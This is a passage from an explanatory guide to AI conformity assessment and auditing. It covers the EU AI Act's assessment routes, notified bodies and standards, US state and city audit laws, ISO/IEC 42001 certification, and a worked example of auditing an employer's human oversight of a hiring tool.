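Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. It is simplest to check first whether the AI belongs to a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, then whether it is a biometric system, and then whether it appears elsewhere in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The order matters because some systems fit more than one description. Since the Digital Omnibus, a product that is also on the list follows the procedure for products, so emotion-recognition software that counts as a medical device goes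 through the medical device procedure.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool, credit scoring, exam grading | The provider |
| Face recognition in crowds, where the provider has fully applied cited standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Face recognition in crowds, without such standards | A notified body |
| The same system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
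| Medical device or lift with a high-risk AI component | Whoever the sector's own law requires |
| Car with AI | Nobody under the AI Act; vehicle law applies |
| Spam filter | Nobody |

The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For all but biometrics, the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control, a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body".

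VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes internal control as checks and document reviews that the provider performs on its own system. The vendor of the scoring tool can therefore judge for itself whether its stop button and instructions satisfy Article 14, and then sell the product. An employer that buys the tool gets no outside opinion unless it asks for one in the contract.

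Recital 125 of the Act explains why lawmakers stopped there. Professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and a recruitment tool poses different kinds of risk, so the recital limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend outside assessment to any of the seven areas through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of notified bodies is therefore a legal reason to keep self-assessment, even if self-assessment works badly.

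Official guidance can overstate when an outside audit is required. *Notification*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, describes a notified body as obligatory whenever an AI system is high-risk. A recruitment software company that relied on it would look for an assessor it does not need.

Some systems in the seven areas are exempt from the assessment. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by format. The provider judges this itself but must document its reasons and register the system, and the European Union's 2026 amending regulation confirms that national authorities can ask for the document. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which includes a tool that scores applicants from their personal data.

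A substantial modification to the system also requires a new assessment, whoever carried out the original. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. An employer should therefore ask its vendor at every major update whether it has reassessed the tool or considers the change a planned one.

### Biometric systems and the missing standards

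The biometric area covers emotion recognition, categorisation by protected characteristics, and remote identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. It does not cover a passport gate that only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be. Some uses are illegal regardless of any assessment. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as one example.

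A biometric provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. It must go to a notified body in any of these cases:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
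- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment concerns only the restricted part.

The citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 does not allow biometric providers to assess themselves. Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17, which is in Section 3, so a biometric provider that follows it still has no cited standard for any Section 2 requirement. If the high-risk duties applied today, every biometric provider would need an outside assessment.

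The duties start on 2 December 2027, and the Commission may have cited more standards by then. Suppose a company wants to launch a system in January 2028 that recognises banned fans in the crowd outside a stadium, and every standard is ready except the one on human oversight. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) at Germany's national accreditation body, summarises the rule as requiring a notified body if standards are unavailable or not fully applied. On that reading, the one missing standard is probably enough to require an outside audit. The Act limits the audit to part of the requirements only where the Commission has restricted a published standard, and it has no similar limit for a standard that is late. The company could still assess itself if the Commission adopted common specifications for human oversight in time.

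The transitional rule largely exempts existing systems, which gives biometric providers a reason to launch before 2 December 2027 without an outside assessment. The shortage of standards strengthens that reason.

### Products with their own safety law

For medical devices, lifts, radio equipment and other products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The new wording of Article 43(3), available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system for AI. A notified body that examines a medical device will therefore also examine its AI and how the manufacturer manages its AI work.

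Most of these product laws draw on eight standard procedures, labelled A to H, which range from a manufacturer's own checks to close supervision by an outside body. Medical devices have their own set. AI in a product counts as high-risk on this route only if the sector's law requires an outside assessment of the product and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. A manufacturer should therefore find out its product's class under the sector's law before reading the AI Act.

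Jacobs and colleagues criticise this design because it ties the AI classification to rules that do not adequately consider AI-specific risks. For example, a toy that talks to children through a chatbot could stay outside the high-risk rules if toy law requires no outside check for that kind of toy, even if the chatbot gives very harmful advice. These are their own views, not the accreditation body's, but the argument follows directly from the two conditions.

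Some sector laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards in full. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements. The Commission has cited none, so these manufacturers have the same problem as the biometric provider. The Omnibus also states that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains AI. A manufacturer might argue from this that it can skip the notified body even without AI standards, but that is risky because the condition about standards is in the same paragraph and is more specific.

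The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles. The AI Act's own assessment does not apply to products in Section B. The Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of industrial robots that prepared for the AI Act using a guide from early 2026 should check which law now governs its assessment.

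### How many notified bodies can assess AI?

The number of notified bodies designated for AI at the end of 2026 is probably zero or close to it. In May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that states could begin designating them only in early 2027, because EU and national implementing acts had to come first. Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep an up-to-date public list of notified bodies, where a provider can check the current number. The provider needs a body listed under the AI Act with the code for its type of system, because a body may assess only the types in its designation. The Omnibus created these codes, such as AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification and AIB 0203 for emotion recognition.

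The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, so the delay comes from the states and the Commission. In its November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus (copy on the Austrian Parliament's website), the Commission listed slow designation of assessment bodies among the threats to the Act's timetable. Germany's upper house cleared the national implementing law only in July 2026. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies welcomed the law and called for working designation procedures to be set up quickly. That association and Team-NB both have an interest in faster designation because their members would earn money from the assessments, but the dates above do not depend on their opinion.

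If designation starts in early 2027, the bodies and their customers will have about 18 months to finish assessments before the product duties begin in August 2028. Biometric providers will have less than a year. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline and says late standards will make each assessment more complex, which would lengthen the queue.

Under the Omnibus, notified bodies already designated under a sector's law may temporarily assess the AI in that sector's products, if the authority has checked certain of their qualifications. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. A recital describes this power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before manufacturers need it, but the article itself sets only the application deadline. A manufacturer that plans to use such a body should ask for written confirmation that its designation will still cover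 AI in August 2028. Biometric systems have no such temporary arrangement, so a private biometric provider may be legally required to use a notified body that does not yet exist. Police and immigration systems are better placed, because a public authority acts as the notified body.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

In the United States, an employer is more likely than a software vendor to need an outside audit. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. A vendor may commission the audit, but the employer remains responsible. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before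 using the tool. Researchers have found that few employers publish the summary.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool and must have no financial stake in the employer or vendor. The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the scoring tool passes 200 of 1,000 applicants, including 132 of 600 men and 68 of 400 women. The selection rate is 22% for men and 17% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.17 / 0.22, or about 0.77. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

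The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.77 may keep using the tool, even though federal guidelines from 1978 used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. The figure could still help a rejected applicant who sues under another law. The required comparisons do not test the reviewers, so the audit would not show whether they catch misread diplomas. They also do not cover career breaks, so the audit would not detect lower scores for people who have had them.

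The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretionary decision, so human involvement can take a tool outside the rule. Under the city's implementing rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The scoring tool with two reviewers is covered because it rejects 680 people a day whose files nobody reads. An employer that gives the score the same weight as the interview and work sample may not need an audit.

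Employers apply this test to themselves, so one might claim that its recruiters weigh all factors equally when they accept nearly every score. The best evidence against such a claim would be the same logs of overrides and reading times that reveal nominal oversight. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use without an audit is a separate violation. Thirty days could therefore cost up to $44,000 for the missing audit alone, a small sum for a large employer.

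### Illinois and the largest AI developers

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies to the companies that build the most powerful models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. California and New York State already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois also requires an annual audit, in which an outside party checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan. The law is not aimed at companies that only build on these models, such as a vendor of recruitment software.

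The audit measures a developer against commitments that it wrote itself, so a cautious plan is harder to satisfy than a vague one. The law also does little to define who may do the audit. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, founders of an AI assurance company, summarise the qualifications: the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence that includes access to experts in frontier model safety, and share no financial interest with the developer. There is no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. The Malackowskis sell assurance and would benefit from a new profession, but developers preparing for 2028 do face this gap, so they should record why they considered their auditor competent.

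### California's rules for auditors

California, by contrast, regulates auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in the state from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses controls or processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit that a customer asked for therefore seems to fall outside the definition unless it also serves that purpose.

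Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the client within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, and each report must include the audit's limitations and the remedies for any deficiencies. These conditions are not yet binding, but an organisation that wants an audit before 2029 can use them as a checklist for choosing an auditor.

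SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, which must show the state agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. An audit under this law can help a developer that is later sued over harm from its model, because the audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. How much it would help is unclear, and it could also hurt the developer, since a report listing a fault the company never fixed would be useful to the person suing. The agency must also look for ways to accept earlier audits against substantially similar requirements, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be able to reuse part of that work once the two sets of requirements have been compared.

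On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the auditor registry, so auditors should confirm the date with the agency.

The order also set a 16 November 2026 deadline for recommendations, developed with national experts, that could make the voluntary system mandatory. They were to cover permanent verifiers inside the leading AI companies, independent checks of those companies' safety frameworks, a government-verified "kill switch" for their models, and reports on incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The recommendations are not binding, so a developer in California still has no duty under these two laws to commission an audit.

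### The federal FRONTIER Act

At the federal level, an outside audit requirement exists only in a bill, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It would require an independent organisation to determine whether a large AI company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This goes further than the Illinois audit, because the outside body would judge the protocols themselves as well as compliance with them. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports the audit provision but has not endorsed the whole bill.

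Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill in September 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The heads of leading AI companies have committed to independent evaluations of their models, but that promise is not a statutory duty.

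### Choosing an audit that no law requires

Even where the law accepts an organisation's own assessment, the organisation may want an outside check, for example because a customer demands one or managers doubt a vendor's self-assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover management systems, but some companies also certify individual AI systems. TÜV Austria's press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises one such scheme, which the company runs with a research centre and a university in Linz. The scheme examines a system's performance and robustness for a defined use, as well as its software development and data protection.

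Some of the experts behind the scheme also sit on the committees that write the European standards, so its criteria may resemble the later rules. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The buyer should ask whether the assessors tested human oversight or only the software.

Whether the scoring tool needs an outside audit depends on which office uses it. If an employer with offices in Berlin and New York buys it from a Californian vendor, the vendor does its own assessment for the EU, the employer needs an annual bias audit for its New York vacancies, and the two new Californian laws require no audit from either.

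| Instrument | Who is covered | What is checked | Who checks | From when | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43(2) | Providers of listed systems such as recruitment and credit scoring | Requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight | The provider | 2 December 2027 | No lawful sale; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 43(1) | Providers of biometric systems | The same requirements | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies cited standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 | As above |
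| AI Act, Article 43(3) | Makers of products such as medical devices with high-risk AI | The same requirements, with those of the product's own law | Whoever the product's law requires | 2 August 2028 | As above, plus penalties under the product's law |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor, every year | Enforced since 5 July 2023 | Up to $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones; no minimum result |
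| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The largest AI developers | Whether the developer followed its safety plan | An independent auditor, every year | 2028 | Skipping the audit breaches state law |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, not developers | Registration, independence and reporting | The state agency; the accountancy board for accountants | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
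| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for the higher tier | Expertise in assessing AI risks | The state agency | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Refusal, suspension or loss of the designation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest AI developers | Whether safety protocols are rigorous enough | An independent organisation | Not in force | None yet |
| Voluntary certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that applies | The requirements of the chosen standard or scheme | A certification body | Available now | No certificate, and possibly a lost contract |

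## How a certification audit is carried out

An organisation seeking certification first has to decide what the certificate should cover. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body examines how the organisation manages AI, while under a product scheme it examines one AI system. A notified body that follows Annex VII of the AI Act examines both. The choice affects how much auditors can learn about human oversight. For example, an auditor of an employer that uses an AI scoring tool can interview its human reviewers, while an assessor of the tool may see only the reviewers' screens and the stop button.

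### Certifying a management system under ISO/IEC 42001

The steps come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, such as those for quality or information security. The organisation applies by describing its activities, sites, staff numbers and AI systems and proposing a scope. An employer that uses AI in recruitment may propose that use as the scope, or it may leave recruitment out and certify only its customer chatbot. The organisation also supplies a statement of applicability, which lists the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, with reasons for leaving any out. One control is to use AI systems in line with their documentation.

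The certification body then calculates the audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on this, followed by nine pages of worked examples. For a sense of scale, the comparable information security standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1, sets a starting point of 5 auditor days for up to 10 people and 8.5 days for 26 to 45 people. Each yearly surveillance audit takes about a third of the initial time, and recertification about two thirds. At those rates, an employer with 40 people in scope would need about 14 auditor days in the first three years (8.5 + 2.8 + 2.8). A narrower scope usually means fewer people and a cheaper audit, which is one reason to check the scope of another organization's certificate.

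In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They look for an AI policy, a risk assessment and an assessment of how the AI systems affect people. They also check that the organisation has planned and begun its own internal audits and management reviews. If much is missing, they postpone stage 2.

Stage 2 happens at least partly on site. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records to find out whether people follow the documents and whether the arrangements work. They can examine only a sample, and their chance of noticing a problem depends on how common it is. If a fault affects 5% of files, an auditor who picks 20 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), while an auditor who picks 60 has a 95% chance. Both would probably miss a fault that affects one file in a thousand. Auditors also sample sites. Under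 the accreditation bodies' usual rules, an initial audit of 25 similar branches covers the head office and at least five branches, the square root of 25.

Auditors record a nonconformity when the organisation does not meet a requirement. It is major if it casts serious doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. An out-of-date version number on a training manual would be minor, but several minor findings on the same point can add up to a major one. The organisation must correct the problem and address its cause. The auditors must verify the remedy for a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, or the certification body has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to remedy it is enough.

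The auditors recommend a result, and someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate is valid for three years. Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision. They cover earlier findings, complaints, changes and a selection of the organisation's activities. Before the three years end, a recertification audit covers the whole system again. The certification body can also audit the organisation at short notice after a complaint or a major change.

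If the organisation refuses surveillance audits or seriously fails to maintain its system, the certification body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the organisation does not solve the problem in that time, the body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

### The auditors and their accreditation

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Everyone involved in the certification process, including the audit team, must be technically competent (ISO, 2025). An experienced quality auditor therefore needs further training before auditing AI management systems, and so does the person who makes the certification decision. The body may bring in outside experts where its own staff lack knowledge. It may not advise its certification clients on AI or carry out their internal audits. During an audit, it may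 point out a weakness but not recommend a specific solution.

The certification body must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard states that this is not product liability. A rejected applicant therefore cannot treat the certificate as the body's guarantee that the scoring tool works.

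National accreditation bodies check that certifiers meet these rules. In the EU, these bodies are non-profit public authorities, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Their assessors read a certifier's files and watch its auditors work at a client. Under the international rules, an accreditation lasts at most five years and requires an on-site assessment at least every two years.

Accreditation covers named activities, so a certifier accredited for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. It may still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any accreditation, since the standard is voluntary. Customers can check a certifier's accreditation in the public register of the accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or COFRAC in France. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the specific rules for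 its auditors, followed only in July 2025. The first certificates therefore came from audits done before those rules were final.

### The notified-body procedure in Annex VII

Annex VII is for providers that need a notified body and for providers of biometric systems that choose to use one. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it largely mirrors Module H1, one of the EU's standard procedures for product assessment. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes an assessment in two parts, one on the provider's quality management system and one on the product's technical documentation.

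For the audit of its quality management system, the company submits a list of the AI systems covered, the technical documentation for each, and a description of how it keeps the quality management system effective. It must also declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several and choose the most lenient. The notified body checks the quality management system against Article 17 of the AI Act and gives reasons for its decision.

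The company makes a separate application for the technical documentation. The notified body then checks the product against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. Its powers increase as the evidence becomes less convincing:

1. It reads the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
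3. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It can examine the model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and on a reasoned request.

The notified body's power to run its own tests matters most for human oversight. If the company tested its screens on its own engineers, the notified body could test them on security guards and include false matches. It could also check whether the second guard sees the first guard's verdict, since the Act requires two people to verify a match separately. The stadium operator, as deployer, is responsible for training two guards and giving them time to look at each match, and the notified body does not assess whether it does so.

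If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate that identifies the system and lists any conditions. If it fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

Article 44 of the Act, rather than Annex VII, limits how long the certificate lasts. The maximum is four years for systems on the Annex III list, such as biometrics, and five for AI in products covered by their own safety laws. The provider can renew the certificate for further periods after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

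Changes can reopen the assessment earlier. The provider must tell the notified body about any intended change to the quality management system, to the list of systems it covers, or to the certified system if the change could affect its compliance or intended purpose. For a change to the certified system, the body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or a new assessment is needed. If the stadium company wanted to sell the same software for finding shoplifters, that would change the intended purpose, so the company could not rely on the old certificate. The notified body also has access to the provider's premises and carries out periodic audits, during which it can test the certified systems again. Annex VII does not specify how often these audits must take place.

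For AI in products such as medical devices, the original Act already included the access to data and models, the extra tests and the retraining rule in the product's own assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendment adds the check on the quality management system and the periodic audits. If the provider of a high-risk system also developed the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays. Notified bodies must accept a simplified form of technical documentation from small and medium-sized companies.

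Notified bodies may still interpret these steps differently. According to VDE, the draft standard prEN 18285 will set common assessment phases and list the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Until it is finished, a provider should ask its notified body in writing what evidence it expects on human oversight.

Official cost estimates are rough and old. In April 2021, the Commission's impact assessment for the Act put outside verification at €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000. The study behind it estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. On these estimates, verification costs at most 4% as much as setting up the quality management system. The estimates predate the standards and the notified bodies, whose fees may be much higher if few bodies are available.

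### EN 18286 and why ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace it

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, covers the whole life of an AI system: design, testing, data, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights. The final text may differ in detail.

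Two of the draft's clauses help an auditor examine human oversight. One requires the provider to write its documentation for auditors and make it available to notified bodies and authorities. The other applies when the provider does not use a cited standard or common specifications for a legal requirement, and it requires the provider to justify its own measures with objective evidence that the requirement is met. No cited standard exists for human oversight yet, so the vendor of the scoring tool has to produce its own evidence for Article 14. A test with seeded errors would be much stronger evidence than a screenshot of a stop button.

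Under the emergency measures of October 2025, the draft of CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) could have skipped the formal vote if its public enquiry had gone well. ETUC reports that the draft missed both thresholds when the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, because too few national members voted in favour and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The drafters worked through the comments and set aside five days in London in March for the disputed ones. The standard then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to its catalogue entry. Because of the failed enquiry, guides based on the October draft may be out of date.

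On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described the standard as harmonised, eleven weeks before the citation that gave it legal effect.

ISO/IEC 42001 looks similar to the draft of EN 18286, which borrows several of its clauses. The main difference is what counts as success. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own AI objectives, within limits. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, so a provider cannot satisfy it by meeting easy goals it set itself. BSI (2026), a British company that sells certification, told customers in a webinar that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers the strategy for regulatory compliance that Article 17 requires. BSI earns money from additional certificates, but the wording of Article 17 supports this claim.

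EN 18286 is for providers, while ISO/IEC 42001 is also for organisations that only use AI. The employer can therefore seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its recruitment department, but EN 18286 is meant for the vendor.

The standards' names may soon cause confusion. ETUC notes that the European standards bodies were preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard, with no intention of harmonising it under the AI Act. A certificate for "EN ISO/IEC 42001" would look more official than one for ISO/IEC 42001 but would have no more legal effect under the Act.

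### Certifying a system: IEEE CertifAIEd

The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor authorised by IEEE decides which criteria apply to the system and its use, and collects the evidence. A separate certifier decides whether to award the mark. IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the programme, so a consultant's CertifAIEd badge is not evidence about any product.

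The vendor of the scoring tool could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also have the tool assessed for the CertifAIEd mark. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditors would check whether the vendor has a working process for finding bias in its products. They might look at the tool as one of several examples, or at a different product. The CertifAIEd assessor would check whether this tool, in this use, meets the bias criteria. A company with a good process can still have a biased product, for instance if the bias appeared after the last internal check.

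The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is meant to remain valid when an organization adds or updates products, because its process for managing them stays in place, but a finding about the tool becomes less reliable with each update. Human oversight is not one of CertifAIEd's four headings, so a buyer should ask whether the assessor examined it under accountability.

Product certification for AI is less developed than management system certification. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a document on how ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certifiers, could apply to AI. As of February 2026, ETUC listed an ISO/IEC project on certification schemes for AI systems and a proposed project on checking whether a system's outputs are correct. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 management system certificate to avoid testing the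 same thing twice.

### Auditing the employer's oversight claim

Suppose the employer applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the scope "use of AI in recruitment". The employer's procedure states that two trained reviewers read 120 selected files a day, that they can stop the tool, and that a test has shown their oversight is effective. The figures in this example are illustrative.

A hurried auditor could work from a checklist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) phrases its steps as questions such as "Is there a risk management system (RMS) in place?" Such questions help an organisation see what is missing, but a document is often enough to answer them. The employer would pass all five items because it has the vendor's instructions for use, two training certificates, a job description that lets reviewers stop the tool, a complete log, and a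 test report in which the reviewers caught 48 of 60 seeded errors.

A more careful auditor starts by comparing the same documents with each other. According to the vendor's instructions, a proper check takes six minutes. With two reviewers and 120 files a day, the procedure allows exactly six minutes per file, so the paperwork is consistent so far.

The auditor then interviews a reviewer without a manager in the room. The reviewer explains that a rejected applicant complained in August that nobody had read their application. Since then, the head of recruitment has required the reviewers to open every file before a rejection goes out, but nobody has changed the written procedure. With 1,000 applications a day, the reviewers have 43 seconds for each.

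An interview is only one person's account, so the auditor checks it against the log. The auditor, not the employer, chooses four days: an ordinary Tuesday, a busy Monday, the day after a software update, and a day when one reviewer was ill. The auditor takes 15 random files from each day. The reviewers closed 52 of the 60 files in under a minute. On the day of the illness, the tool sent its rejections as usual, although the procedure requires it to hold them when a reviewer is away.

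The log also shows that the reviewers changed 1% of all scores in the past month. The vendor estimates in its documentation that the tool errs in 5% of cases. If that estimate is right, the reviewers corrected at most one error in five, even if every change they made was justified. The auditor can calculate this limit without rereading any applications. The low rate of changes could also mean that the tool is more accurate than the vendor estimates.

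Next the auditor asks for the raw data behind the 80% detection rate. The test took place in March, when the reviewers had six minutes per file, so the result does not apply to their present work. The reviewers caught all 40 wrong postcodes but only 8 of the 20 misread diplomas, the scenario that the employer's risk assessment rated most serious. The employer also set its 70% pass mark the day after the test.

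Finally, the auditor asks the reviewer to stop the tool in the test environment, but the stop button is greyed out. An update in September reset the reviewers' accounts, and now only the IT department can stop the tool, although the job description still gives reviewers that power.

| Evidence | Checklist | Closer audit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Pass: the employer has them | Fail: they call for six minutes per file, and reviewers have 43 seconds |
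| Training | Pass: two certificates | Fail: nobody checked whether the course taught the reviewers to recognise misread diplomas |
| Authority | Pass: the job description grants it | Fail: the reviewers' accounts cannot stop the tool |
| Logs | Pass: they are complete | Fail: reviewers closed 52 of 60 sampled files in under a minute, and rejections went out on a day when the procedure required a hold |
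| Oversight test | Pass: 48 of 60 errors caught | Fail: the test conditions no longer apply, and reviewers missed 12 of 20 misread diplomas |

The auditor would probably report fewer than five major nonconformities. The reading times, the ignored instructions and the outdated test have the same cause, so they could form one major finding about workload. The missing stop function is a separate major finding. The training gap might be minor, because the employer can soon evaluate whether its training worked, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires where applicable. Other auditors might grade these problems differently, but none should pass the oversight arrangements as they stand.

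The IT department can restore the reviewers' access within an hour, but the employer also has to find out why nobody noticed the problem for weeks, and may conclude that it needs to test the stop function after every update. To solve the workload problem, it could hire more reviewers, or go back to reviewing the 120 selected files and tell applicants truthfully how it reviews them. The auditor is not allowed to recommend either option. The employer would then have to repeat the seeded-error test at its real working speed, and the auditor would check the result before anyone decides on the certificate.

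This audit checked the employer against its own promises. The draft of EN 18286 uses the usual management-system definition of effectiveness, the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", so an employer that plans little can still meet it. If this employer had promised only that somebody would look at a few files each week, the auditor would have found no breach in the log. The auditor could still question whether such a plan is a reasonable response to the risks, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess and treat them. But the standard sets no minimum detection rate, so a determined employer could defend a weak plan for a long time.

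### How to read a certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate names an organisation, a scope, a standard and a period of validity, each of which can cover less than a customer assumes.

- **Holder**: a certificate for the vendor is no evidence about the employer's reviewers, and one for a parent company may not include the subsidiary that makes the tool.
- **Scope**: if it mentions only customer service, the auditors did not look at recruitment.
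- **Dates**: the certification body may have suspended a certificate that still appears on a company's website, so it is worth asking the body directly.
- **Certifier**: the accreditation mark shows whether an accreditation body supervises the certifier for this standard.

A valid certificate with the right scope is evidence that competent outsiders examined how the organisation manages AI, sampled its records, and found no major problem left unresolved, which is more than a vendor's own assurance provides. But Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?* points out that the standard governs the management system around AI and does not certify that a model is safe, unbiased or free of errors. Bright Defense is a vendor writing for companies that want the certificate, so it has little reason to understate the certificate's value. The rules for certification bodies also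 forbid certificate holders from using the mark to suggest that their products are certified.

An Annex VII certificate is stronger evidence about a system because a notified body has checked the system against the law, including the requirement that people can oversee it, but the certificate is not evidence that any particular deployer oversees the system well.

None of these certificates includes a detection rate. An employer choosing between two vendors with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates should also ask for each vendor's statement of applicability, the nonconformities from its last audit, and the results of any oversight test, including how many minutes reviewers had for each file.

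## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

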